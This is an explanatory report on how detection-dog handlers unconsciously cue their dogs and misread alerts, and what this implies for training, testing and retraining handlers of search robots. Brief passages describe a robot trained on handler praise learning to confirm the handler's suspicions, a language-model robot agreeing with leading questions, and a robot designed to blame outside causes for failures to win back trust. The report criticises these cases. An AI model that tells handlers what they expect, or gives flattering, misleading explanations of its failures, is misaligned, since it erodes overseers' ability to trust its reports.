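If the handler cued the dog, they may have read its behaviour correctly, because the dog did give its trained signal. Their mistake was not realising that they had caused it. If the dog only sniffed, the handler misread it. The experiment can't separate these cases, because the handlers called the alerts, the observers didn't judge whether the dogs had given them, and nobody filmed the searches. Lit, a former detection-dog handler, told UC Davis that researchers should repeat the study with video.

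While training and testing teams, Papet found that handlers can cue a dog by circling back to a spot, tapping surfaces, tightening the leash or standing still. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* adds that handlers may walk faster past places they think are empty and linger where they expect a find. Letting the dog off the leash reduces these cues but doesn't remove them all.

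Cueing can also produce correct answers, which makes it harder to notice. *Feasibility study on using a detection dog to localize hibernacula* tested a dog trained to find adders at their winter shelters. At one site the dog indicated the right place, but the handler had unintentionally directed it there, probably because of what the handler knew from earlier surveys. The researchers didn't count the find as independent evidence. A handler working without researchers would probably have remembered it as a success for the dog.

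Ensminger and Papet explain that if the handler passes a hunch to the dog, the dog's alert can't independently support the hunch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a handler thinks there is a 50% chance that a car contains explosives. Without cues from the handler, the dog alerts at 90% of cars with explosives and 10% of cars without them, so an alert would raise the chance to 90%. But in some searches the dog alerts only because it picks up on the handler's suspicion, and those alerts leave the chance at 50%.

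| Searches in which the dog follows the handler's suspicion | Alerts at cars with explosives | Alerts at cars without explosives | Chance of explosives after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 92% | 28% | 77% |
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 63% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The more the dog follows the handler, the more it agrees with them. A dog that would confirm half of the handler's suspicions if it worked independently would confirm three-quarters if it followed the handler in half of its searches. The handler could feel that the partnership is improving.

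### Does knowing that a room is empty help?

In a 2020 experiment, *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall gave some handlers accurate information instead of deceiving them. Twenty professional teams and 39 sport teams each searched three areas, with one target in each of the first two and none in the third. The researchers told about half of the handlers that there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty, and told the others nothing about the number.

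Handlers who knew about the empty area called no fewer false alerts there than handlers who didn't, in either the professional or the sport group. They should have called fewer if expecting a target leads to false alerts. Of all the handlers in each group, 40% of professionals and 51% of sport handlers called a false alert in the empty area. Eight sport handlers had found both targets and knew there were only two, but two of them still called another alert.

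This is only weak evidence that expectations don't matter, because the instructions may not have changed what the handlers expected. In a questionnaire after the searches, the two groups reported similar expectations of finding a target in the third area. One possible reason is that professional teams missed half of the targets in the first area and 35% in the second. A handler who knew there were two targets but had found only one could reasonably expect the other to be in the third area. With just ten professional teams in each group, the experiment could also have missed a fairly large difference.

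Sport teams who didn't know the number of targets spent 69 seconds longer in the empty area than those who did, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. The two experiments may be compatible because DeChant and colleagues told handlers how many targets there were, while Lit and colleagues told them exactly where to find one. Knowing the number may affect when handlers stop searching, whereas a marked spot gives them somewhere to linger and makes an ambiguous sniff there look meaningful.

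A handler could read a dog's alert correctly and still be wrong about whether the target is present, because some false alerts are the dog's own error. Adelaide University's *Hungry scent detection dogs more likely to ‘cry wolf’* describes a study in which six dogs worked with an automated system before or after their morning meal. They correctly identified the target about 90% of the time in both conditions, but gave more false alarms when they were hungry.

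### Signs that the team did not use

DeChant and colleagues filmed the searches, so they could also look at what the dogs did when a team missed a target. Sport dogs sniffed at the missed target for 3.0 seconds longer than at a similar spot three metres away, and professional dogs for 9.5 seconds longer. The dogs' behaviour therefore held information about the target, even though the team gave no alert. Either the dog didn't signal clearly or the handler overlooked the signal it gave. The handlers' years of experience made no detectable difference to how much longer the dogs sniffed at the target.

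The handlers had less to go on than the researchers, who knew where the target was and could compare the sniffing there with sniffing at another spot afterwards, so it would be unfair to fault the handlers for missing the difference. A handler watches the dog sniff all over a room, and some dogs sniff for a long time where there is no target. Calling an alert at every long sniff would find more targets but also raise more false alarms. To find out whether the extra sniffing is a useful sign, researchers would need to compare it with the longest sniffs elsewhere in the room.

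Mallikarjun, Swartz and colleagues (2023), in *Canine detection of chronic wasting disease (CWD) in laboratory and field settings*, recorded the dogs' behaviour and the handlers' judgements separately. They trained three pet dogs to find droppings from deer with a fatal brain disease, then tested them outdoors with samples in buried jars. Neither the handler nor the researcher present knew which jars held infected samples. Two people identified the dogs' alerts from video, and the handlers judged whether each alert was correct.

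| Sample | Number | Dog alerted | Handler believed the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Healthy | 78 | 14 | 8 |

The handlers believed 16 alerts, and half of those were false. All six alerts they rejected were false, which would happen only about 4% of the time if they had picked six at random, so they weren't just guessing. But they leaned strongly towards believing the dog. Counting their perfect score on the correct alerts as 7.5 out of 8 gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.35 and a response bias (c) of about −0.86. These values are close to those of the invented Handler B, who tended to assume that the robot had stopped for a good reason.

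These figures combine results from only three handlers, all fairly new to searching in the field, so they don't show how well experts would do. The method is more valuable than the result because it lets researchers tell a dog's mistakes from its handler's.

### What years of practice can hide

There is little sign that experience protects handlers from these mistakes. In DeChant and colleagues' study, years of experience had no detectable effect on false alerts. But the researchers counted years of working with detection dogs in general, so they could have missed a benefit from knowing one particular dog.

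In *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions*, Volmary (2026) tested 70 teams whose experience ranged from less than a year to more than eight. Mantrailing dogs smell something a person has worn and follow that person's trail. In the main test, four strangers set off in different directions from a crossing, and the dog had to choose the trail that matched a worn sock. Sometimes the sock belonged to someone who wasn't there, so the dog was supposed to follow none of the trails. Neither the handlers nor the people with them knew the right answer.

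The teams were right in 18% of 94 trials, while chance would have given 20%. Fourteen of the 70 teams succeeded in the first round. Volmary retested these teams and six others whose dogs had shown some interest in the right trail, and only three of the 20 succeeded. Five teams took a third test and all failed. More experience, more frequent training and formal certification did not help.

Volmary suggests that the dogs had come to rely on their handlers and surroundings instead of the scent, and that more training can make a team's routine steadier without making it more accurate. That is plausible, but the study didn't compare these trials with others in which the handlers knew the route. The case for cueing would be much stronger if the same teams had done well in such trials. Volmary also warns against applying the results to detection dogs, which look for a better-defined scent. Still,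 about 60% of the dogs had passed at least part of a mantrailing exam, so neither years of practice nor formal exams had exposed the problem.

Knowing a partner well can make a handler's mistakes harder to catch. Ensminger and Papet describe a Nebraska case, decided in 2000, in which a state trooper said that his dog Robbie had alerted to drugs in a car. Robbie was trained to scratch at the strongest source of a scent, but he hadn't scratched. The trooper said that Robbie had sniffed more intensely in certain places, and acknowledged that perhaps only someone familiar with the dog would recognise this. The defence's experts saw nothing on the video to suggest that Robbie had found drugs. The court ruled that an alert has to be something other people can observe.

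The trooper may have been right about Robbie, since detection dogs seem to have individual habits. But if only the handler can see a sign, no one else can check it, and the handler may be inclined to see what they expect. Getting a second opinion from another handler would not be simple, because a dog may work worse for someone new, as some of the dogs tested by Jamieson and colleagues did.

Many handlers also dislike the suggestion that they influence their dogs. WSIU reports that some police dog handlers don't think unconscious cueing is possible, and that Lit now calls her study "a real career-ender". Handlers who are sure they never cue their dogs have no reason to test for it.

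### Which of these mistakes can happen with a robot?

A handler's expectations can affect how they interpret any robot, even one that behaves the same way for everyone. Suppose a fire officer tells the handler that the building probably has a gas leak, and the robot then stops silently at a doorway. The handler is right to think that gas is more likely than usual, because of the officer's warning. But if every likely cause produces the same silent stop, the stop gives no further evidence of a leak. A handler who reports that the robot has confirmed the leak has mistaken their expectation for new evidence.

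Ensminger and Papet compare the church experiment to a case where police tell a handler that a suspect has left drugs in a car, so the dog will seem to be performing badly if it finds none. They think an officer who is merely suspicious of a driver has a weaker expectation of finding drugs. Search robots will often be used in situations like the first, because people tend to send them where they already suspect a hazard.

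A robot can't respond to a tense voice or a lingering look unless its designers have given it a way to, but its handler can still influence the result by deciding where it searches. Suppose a gas sensor gives a false alarm on 2% of passes, and each pass is independent. If the handler suspects one room and sends the robot past it ten times, the chance of at least one false alarm there is 18%, compared with 2% for each of the other rooms, which the robot passes once. Mallikarjun and colleagues similarly warn that letting a dog search one area too many times can lead to a false alert.

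Real cueing becomes possible when the robot responds to its handler or learns from them. A robot that learns from ratings may learn to stop at doors that look dangerous to its handler, if the handler praises it for those stops. Its stops would then be worth less as evidence of gas, just like the alerts of a dog that follows its handler's suspicions. *How to Cooperate with Intelligent Machines* (Lamballais Tessensohn, van der Vecht and Eikelboom, 2018) describes work on robots that take direction from people's gestures and eye gaze. This could make teamwork easier, but it would also let a handler cue the robot without meaning to. If the robot answers questions through a language model, the handler could even cue it through wording, for example by asking "Is that gas?", which invites agreement, instead of "Why did you stop?"

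Cueing can also affect experiments in which a hidden person operates a seemingly autonomous robot, because the operator may notice what participants expect. *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* warns that cueing is possible with any test subject, including adult humans. The researcher who drove Spot for the West Point cadets could have slowed the robot near a building because the cadets seemed worried about the building, and the cadets might then have thought the robot had noticed something.

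People who run a test can also cue the handler. *Explosive detection canines in the field*, which reports a certification trial for explosives dogs, acknowledges that the assessors may have unintentionally given handlers clues about where the targets were, and that the handlers could then have passed these clues to their dogs. A robot that doesn't respond to its handler couldn't pick up the clues this way, but they could still make the handler seem better at reading the robot than they are.

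### Robots that soldiers mourned or hated

Handlers may also misread a robot because of how they feel about it. Attachment, an emotional bond with the robot, is easy to confuse with anthropomorphism, which means ascribing human traits to it. A handler can anthropomorphise a robot without being attached to it, for example by deciding that it is spiteful.

Bomb-disposal robots have inspired both affection and hatred. IEEE Spectrum's *Will Human Soldiers Ever Trust Their Robot Comrades?* describes a funeral at Camp Taji in Iraq for Boomer, a small remote-controlled robot that a roadside bomb had destroyed. Soldiers fired a 21-gun salute and decorated the robot with a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart. A Marine who served in Iraq remembered a robot that accelerated, steered and stopped for no apparent reason, and drove itself into a ditch beside a suspected bomb two or three times a week. His team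 eventually drove it over a bomb's pressure plate on purpose.

The Marine had a fairly good idea of what his robot would do, and evidently hadn't learned this through affection for it. He called it obnoxious, which describes the behaviour without explaining it. A handler who thinks a robot is being difficult may be less likely to look for a bad radio link or a faulty motor controller.

Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US bomb-disposal personnel about their robots for research published in 2013. The interviewees were clear that the robots were tools, but many gave them names, and some felt sad or angry when one was destroyed. Some said they could tell who was operating a robot from how it moved, which suggests that people can learn to recognise small differences in a machine's movements. But those differences came from a colleague's driving, so recognising them wouldn't necessarily help someone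 understand a robot that drove itself.

Carpenter's interviewees said that their feelings about the robots did not affect their work. But Lamballais Tessensohn and colleagues relay a report that some bomb-disposal teams became so attached to a robot that they hesitated to send it on dangerous tasks, which would defeat its purpose of taking risks in place of people. Neither account is conclusive, because people may not notice how their feelings influence them, and the report of hesitant teams is second-hand.

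Experiments have mostly examined how people treat a robot, not whether they understand it. In 2015, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal asked people to hit a small, insect-like robot with a mallet. People who scored higher on a measure of empathic concern hesitated more, and this relationship was stronger when the robot was introduced with a story. This supports the idea that feelings can make people less willing to risk a robot, but it doesn't show that they would also misjudge what the robot was doing.

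The 2025 experiment with an attentive robot dog comes closer, because the robot's friendliness apparently made students more willing to copy its wrong answers. But the students had only just met the robot, and nobody tested how well they could read it, so it is still unknown whether attachment changes how a handler interprets a robot's behaviour. A fond handler might, for instance, see an unexplained stop as caution when another handler would check for a fault.

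Sucher and colleagues write that dog teams build good working relationships through repeated practice in realistic conditions, not through companionship alone. Similar practice with a robot could make a handler both fonder of it and better at reading it, so a fond handler might read the robot well even if the fondness didn't help.

### When thinking of a robot as a person helps

Anthropomorphism is sometimes useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can often predict a complicated system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them, which he called the intentional stance. Someone playing a chess program can expect it to protect its queen without knowing anything about its code. Working out the move from the program's instructions would take far too long.

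A handler can use the same shortcut. Suppose a search robot turns away from an open door and heads for another entrance. "It wants to get into that room, but it thinks this door is closed" describes the machine in human terms, but it could be a good summary of what the software is doing. The robot may have a destination and a map that wrongly shows the door as closed. The handler can then predict that the robot will ignore the door until its map changes and will probably try the other entrance.

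Explaining a robot's behaviour by its goals works less well when a fault causes the behaviour. A robot that stands still because its motor is broken isn't pursuing a goal. The participants in Bristol who put their robots' silence down to selfishness saw a motive in something that had a technical cause.

Lamballais Tessensohn and colleagues ask whether giving a machine a personality would help teamwork, harm it or make no difference. The effect on how well a handler reads the robot may depend on whether its apparent personality is related to its work. A robot that moves hesitantly when its sensor readings are uncertain gives the handler useful information in a familiar form, but hesitation added to make it endearing makes real uncertainty harder to spot.

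Handlers can also check some descriptions of a robot in human terms more easily than others. If a handler says that the robot thinks the door is closed, someone can check its map, but nothing on the map would show whether the robot is stubborn, and that description would fit almost any stop.

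## How should joint training be designed, tested and renewed when the robot changes?

A handler who thinks a robot is stubborn will probably keep thinking so until something proves them wrong. Training can correct this belief if handlers have to say what they think the robot is doing and then find out whether they were right. Nobody seems to have tested a complete training programme for robot handlers, and even for dog teams, Sucher and colleagues found little research on how different training practices affect performance in the field. The steps below are reasonable candidates for such a programme, but some have much better support than others.

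| Step | What the handler does | Best support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Observes the robot working alone | Direct, from short videos |
| Predict | Commits to an answer before each outcome | Mostly argument |
| Vary | Practises in different conditions and with planned failures | Direct for contrasting examples, dog studies for the rest |
| Work blind | Reads runs when nobody present knows the answer | Dog studies |
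| Get feedback | Learns the true cause and where the reading went wrong | Direct, but from related tasks |
| Review | Checks readings from real missions against the evidence | Argument |

### Watching and predicting

One Subterranean Challenge handler suggested that newcomers start by watching the robots work alone. People who had only watched two videos of the bottle-opening robot predicted its actions much better than chance. Some of their success probably came from common sense about how to open a bottle, but watching takes little effort and seems to teach people something. Trainers should include runs that go badly, so that newcomers' first impressions aren't too favourable.

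After that, the handler should write down a prediction before seeing each outcome. Someone who sees the gas reading first can easily believe they knew it all along. The evidence that predicting helps people learn is thin, though. Narayan's 2025 study suggested that people remember more if they also explain their predictions, but the differences were not statistically significant. Asking for a reason takes only a few seconds, so it seems worth doing anyway.

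The handler should also say how sure they are of each reading. If only six in ten of the readings they call 90% certain are correct, they are overconfident, which a count of correct answers alone would not show.

### Practising failures

The best evidence for varied practice comes from Horter and colleagues' 2023 experiment. People recognised a robot arm's style of movement better in new positions after seeing right and wrong examples side by side. For a search robot, the trainer could use the same doorway twice, once with simulated gas and once with a cut radio link, before moving to other doorways.

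Training in new settings matters because learners can memorise the wrong thing. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* describes dogs that had learned to detect cancer but did worse with samples from new patients, apparently because they had memorised the training samples instead of learning the smell those samples shared. The review recommends training with many samples that differ in everything except the target. A robot handler who always practises in one building could similarly learn that the robot stopping at the third door means gas.

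Dog teams can also improve quickly with practice in a difficult condition. In the certification trial reported in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, teams at one site found one explosive in taped-up boxes 5% of the time on the first day and 67% on the second. However, 20 teams did the first search and 12 did the second, and at another site detection of a different explosive fell from 92% to 35%. *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* (2026) reports that less than a day of targeted training may have helped dogs with sealed parcels, but they may have improved just by repeating the test.

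To stage a failure, a trainer might cover the camera, disconnect a sensor or interrupt the radio link, with an emergency stop within reach. The most useful failures to practise may be those that look like normal work, such as the ones Robinette and colleagues removed from their virtual maze. A training course should include these failures and explain them to handlers afterwards.

If half of all training runs fail, handlers may learn to expect failure too often. They probably need some sessions with many failures, to learn what failures look like, and others with almost none, to practise staying alert. The sessions with few failures will be dull, as screening 500 cars is.

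### Blind trials

NIST's *Double-Blind Assessment* defines a double-blind trial for dog teams as one in which neither the handler nor the assessor knows where the target is or whether there is one. In a single-blind trial, the assessor knows and can unintentionally give the answer away, for example by going quiet as the dog nears the target.

The dog-research review points out that only double-blind trials match real operations, where nobody knows the answer, and cites studies in which dogs performed worse once testing became double-blind. In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant and colleagues had 14 professional and 39 sport teams each do one search while the experimenter watched and another while she faced a wall. Accuracy was statistically similar in the two searches, but with only one search of each kind per team, the experiment could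 easily have missed a modest effect.

These results concern blind trials as tests, and the case for using them as training is weaker. Sucher and colleagues write that teams are likely to benefit from training in the double-blind conditions in which they will work. This is plausible, but establishing it would require comparing teams trained with and without blinding.

In blind training with dogs, nobody present knows the answer, so nobody can promptly reward the dog for being right. Rewarding every alert encourages false ones, but the dog may lose interest if it is never rewarded. One solution is for someone out of sight to confirm the answer, though the dog has to get used to a short delay.

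A robot with fixed software needs no reward, so blind testing should be easier. A computer could choose the cause of each stop at random, and a technician could set it up and leave before the handler and assessor arrive. The computer would reveal the cause only after the handler had entered an answer. Some runs should contain no hazard, or the handler will learn to expect one every time. If the robot learns from its handler's reactions, the trainer should turn that learning off during the trial so that the handler can't cue the robot.

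### Feedback and review

Handlers need feedback on their understanding of the robot as well as on how the run went. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, 150 people taught a virtual robot a puzzle and got different kinds of feedback. Feedback based on what they had been trying to convey worked significantly better than feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback, and it reduced misconceptions about how the robot learned. This probably also applies to reading a robot's behaviour, although that is a different task from teaching one. For example, a handler who correctly says "gas" but gives the reason "it always stops at metal doors" still needs that reasoning corrected.

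Missions are worth reviewing because real sites produce situations no trainer thought of. But teams will naturally want to review the runs that went wrong, so they may never check the readings that nobody questioned. It would be better to review every incident plus a random sample of ordinary stops, perhaps one in ten. The robot's log can't show what the robot missed, so someone also has to use another instrument to check a few of the rooms it reported clear.

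Regular practice has to continue after certification. The standard for explosives dogs recommends at least 16 hours of maintenance training a month, but handlers told Sucher and colleagues that organisations varied in how they carried out and monitored this training.

### Training the handler or changing the robot

Practice can't help a handler work out why a robot has stopped unless the robot gives some sign of the cause. Designers can add movements or lights that signal what the robot is about to do, make its paths more legible, or have it explain its actions or show how confident it is. The online studies of Spot's body movements and of legible motion found that these two changes help even people who have had no training, though Spot's movements did not significantly change trust.

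Confidence displays have a more mixed record. In *Is It My Looks?* (2018), Wang, Pynadath and colleagues had 61 students at a US military college work with a simulated scout robot. In each of eight missions, the robot checked 15 buildings and reported whether each was safe. The student then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time, or go in without it and risk injury. The robot was wrong about three of the 15 buildings because its sound and video processors were faulty. In half of the missions, it also stated its confidence, for example 78%.

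| Average result | Report only | Report and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (out of 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt they understood its decisions (out of 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Followed the robot | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Made the right decision | 69% | 85.1% |
| Identified the faulty components | 41.4% | 27.5% |

The students trusted the robot more when it stated its confidence, but followed it less. If the right decision always matched what was in the building, the averages imply that the share of wrong reports they followed fell from nearly all to about a third, while the share of right reports they followed rose from 86% to 90%. The display helped them tell right reports from wrong ones because the faulty units sometimes gave the robot conflicting evidence, which lowered its stated confidence when it was wrong.

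Students who saw the confidence figure also felt that they understood the robot better, but they were worse at working out what was wrong with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that students without the figure had to learn from experience when to believe the robot, and tried to work out the fault in the process. A handler who relied on the display could make good decisions until it failed, but might then know less about the robot than someone who had never had a display.

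*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the quality of a machine's confidence estimate matters. In two rounds with eight people each, participants worked with two image classifiers, each right 80% of the time, that asked for help when they seemed likely to be wrong. One used the probability that ordinary classifiers assign to their chosen label, which is often high even for mistakes. The other used an additional network trained to predict whether the label was correct. Participants trusted the second classifier about 40% more, and the team performed about 5% better with it.

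The samples were very small and there was no robot, but the result fits the earlier one. People did better because the machine asked for help at better moments, so they didn't need to become more skilled at spotting its mistakes. Before teaching handlers to rely on a search robot's confidence score, a trainer should therefore check how often the robot is right when it reports, for example, 78% confidence. Handlers should also do some runs with the display off.

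### Explanations and apologies after a failure

Robots can also try to win back trust after something goes wrong. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) defines a "trust violation" as any behaviour by an AI system that lowers a person's trust in it, and "trust repair" as the system's attempts to restore that trust. By this definition, an honest warning about a broken sensor could count as a violation. Whether repair is good depends on whether the person was right to lose trust.

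In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot refused to come when called because it was helping someone leave the building. It told half of the players only that it was busy and told the other half why. Trust fell sharply in both groups, from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5, although the robot had a good reason to refuse. By the end, trust had recovered to 7.89 among players who got the explanation and 6.21 among the others, a significant difference.

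The explanation therefore helped players recover trust that the robot deserved, but it didn't reduce their initial loss of trust. The short refusal, "I'm busy", was rude, so some of the difference may come from tone. The researchers didn't ask players to predict when the robot would refuse again, which would have shown whether they had learned anything about it.

Apologies and promises seem to do less. In the 2018 scout experiment, the robot sometimes acknowledged its errors and promised to update its algorithms after the mission, but this had no significant overall effect on trust or decisions. The students never worked with that robot again, so they couldn't see whether it kept the promise. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* found that a robot's apologies and expressions partly repaired trust, but its performance mattered more. After one failure, 90%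 of participants were willing to let the robot try again, compared with 63% after two, which seems sensible. The study recommends that after repeated errors, the robot should switch to a mode in which a person confirms its work. This would improve safety more than a better apology would.

Research on trust repair can also lead designers to choose the wrong explanation. Webb and colleagues describe a navigation experiment in which people regained the most trust when the robot blamed an outside cause. A designer who wanted only to raise trust could have the robot blame an outside cause, such as the weather, every time. An explanation is more useful if it includes a fault the handler can check and when that fault is likely to happen again, even if the handler then trusts the robot less.

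### When a better system makes a worse team

An update can make what a handler has learned about a robot wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions about those patients, even though the program is more accurate overall.

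In an experiment, online workers had to decide whether objects were defective. A program called Marvin recommended an answer, and the worker could either accept it or get a perfect answer but earn nothing on that object. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The correct answers were random, so workers couldn't learn the task itself, only which objects Marvin got wrong, such as every blue square.

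Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 objects. For some workers, the new version made no new kinds of error, and their results improved. For others, it made errors where the old version had been right. These teams did worse than they would have with no update, because the workers had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

This can happen because of how the payments work. Suppose blue squares make up 20% of the objects and the old Marvin is wrong about all of them. The new Marvin gets every blue square right but is wrong about a different 15% of objects.

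| Worker | Version of Marvin | Average earnings per object |
|---|---|---|
| Knows to reject its answers on blue squares | Old | 3.2 cents |
| Still rejects its answers on blue squares | New | 0.2 cents |
| Newcomer who accepts everything | New | 1.0 cent |
| Has learned the new errors | New | 3.4 cents |

In this worked example, an experienced worker who understood the old version of Marvin well and keeps using the old rule earns less than a newcomer who knows nothing about Marvin.

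Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users know with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

In the example, the old version was right about 80% of objects and both versions were right about 65%, so C is 65/80, or 0.81. The researchers also trained real prediction programs on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The versions trained on more data performed better in all six comparisons, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version was wrong about 60% of the cases that the old one had got right.

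Developers can reduce this by changing what they train the program to minimise:

total penalty = L + λ × D

The updated version is trained with the usual penalty for errors (L) plus an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right (D), and λ sets how much the extra penalty counts. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate λ could make updates more compatible with the old version with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility could reduce accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring compatibility to each user, which would suit a robot that has one regular handler.

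### Can people tell whether an update helped?

The 2019 experiment involved no robot, and no one seems to have repeated it with a physical one. The closest later test used a simulated agent. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) analysed data from 280 people who corrected the agent as it crossed a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the software chose the new version of the agent that best matched the corrections. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse, and let most of them compare the old and new versions and choose which to keep.

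The grid on which people watched the two versions made a large difference to how often they chose the better one. When an update made the agent worse across a set of 18 grids, people who watched both versions on the grid where they had given their corrections chose the better one only 42.0% of the time. Those who watched them on a grid where the versions' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The first group could easily be misled because an update that fixed the problem they had just corrected could still cause trouble elsewhere.

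This improved discrimination, because people became better at rejecting bad updates. However, those who saw the familiar grid agreed more strongly that the demonstration had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent. Overall satisfaction with the demonstrations did not differ significantly. A handler who asks to see the new robot at the old doorway may therefore be satisfied without finding out what has changed.

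Before installing an update, engineers could run the old and new versions of a search robot in simulation to find the situations where the two behave most differently. The handler could then watch both versions side by side in those situations. Solomon and colleagues suggest combining such examples with familiar ones, and leave tests with robots to future work.

The compatibility score also needs extending for handlers, because a robot's work can improve while its behaviour becomes harder to interpret. Suppose the old version backed away from a doorway only when it detected gas, but the new one also does so when its battery is low. The new version may find every leak the old one found, yet its handler could mistake a low battery for gas. A second score could measure the fraction of the handler's correct readings that would still be right after the update. If a handler had read 24 stops correctly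 and only 18 of those readings would still be right, the score would be 0.75.

### Robots that keep learning, replacement units and new handlers

A robot that learns continuously has no obvious release date after which to retrain its handler. Each change may be too small to notice, but they can add up. If each nightly update kept 98% of the handler's correct readings of the robot valid, and the handler learned nothing new, only about 55% would still be valid after 30 nights. A team could avoid this by freezing the robot's behaviour between scheduled releases and testing the handler at each one. Because a freeze would delay improvements, the team should still install urgent safety fixes at once, but rely on the robot less until the handler has seen what changed.

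In principle, a replacement robot with the same software should require little retraining beyond getting used to its individual quirks, if both robots have the same settings and have learned the same things.

New handlers need the full programme, even if the robot has an excellent record, because the previous handler's skill doesn't transfer with the robot. If the robot has adapted to the previous handler, it may also act as if the new one works the same way. In the drilling task used to study cross-training, for example, a robot might wait for the new person to place all the screws because the last one always did. Engineers could reset what the robot has learned about the previous handler while keeping what it has learned about the task.

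### A readiness test

After training, the handler could take a blind test of 30 paused runs, half stopped for hazards and half for faults, and say why the robot stopped in each. A score of 24 (80%) would be much better than guessing, which would produce 24 or more correct answers less than once in a thousand tests. But it wouldn't establish that the handler would be right 80% of the time on similar runs.

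The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 30, it runs from about 63% to 90%. The handler might really be right less than two-thirds of the time and have had a good day. More runs narrow the range:

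| Correct readings | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| 48 of 60 | 80% | 68% to 88% |
| 240 of 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |
| 29 of 30 | 97% | 83% to 99% |
| 88 of 100 | 88% | 80% to 93% |

A test can certify that a handler is at least 80% accurate only if the whole confidence interval for their score lies at or above 80%, so a score of exactly 80% is never enough. On a 30-run test, the handler would need 29 correct answers, and someone whose true accuracy was 90% would pass only about 18% of the time. With 100 runs and a pass mark of 88, the same handler would pass about 80% of the time, while one whose true accuracy was 80% would pass less than 3% of the time.

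Even 100 runs would leave uncertainty about how often the handler recognises hazards, which matters more than the overall recognition rate. If the handler in the 30-run test recognised 12 of the 15 hazards, the interval for hazards would be 55% to 93%. A team that cares most about gas should therefore set a separate pass mark for hazards and include more of them. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, so 30 stops at one doorway would give the assessor less information than 30 stops in different places.

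Certification of explosives-detection dog teams offers a useful comparison. The standard requires a team to find at least 90% of targets and give false alerts at less than 10% of other samples. None of the 54 teams assessed in the certification trial met it. The best team found 88% of targets with a 6% false-alert rate, which is close enough that it might have passed on another day. Teams that did well on the standard searches also tended to do well in more realistic ones, so such a test probably measures something that matters in the field, but there is no similar evidence yet for tests of robot handlers.

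### When to test again

A handler's result applies to a particular version of the robot and the conditions in the test. Retesting is warranted when:

- an update changes how the robot moves, signals or decides to stop
- the robot gets a new sensor, or the team starts to look for a new hazard
- the team moves to a different kind of site, such as from dry offices to smoky tunnels
- the handler returns after a long break
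- the handler misreads the robot in a way that neither they nor the trainer can explain.

No study of robot handlers establishes how long a break is too long, so any fixed interval would be a guess. Teams could start with frequent short checks and space them out if scores don't drop.

A short check can show that a handler may need a full test, but it can't certify the handler. Suppose a handler who was 90% accurate before an update reads 20 new runs afterwards, and 14 or fewer correct answers trigger a full test. A handler who is still 90% accurate will trigger it only about 1% of the time, and one who has dropped to 60% will trigger it about 87% of the time. The check will usually miss a drop to 80%, which would trigger the full test only about 20% of the time. The runs should be a random sample of the robot's normal work. Runs chosen because the robot's old and new versions behave differently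 are good for teaching, but they would make the handler's score lower than it would be in normal work.
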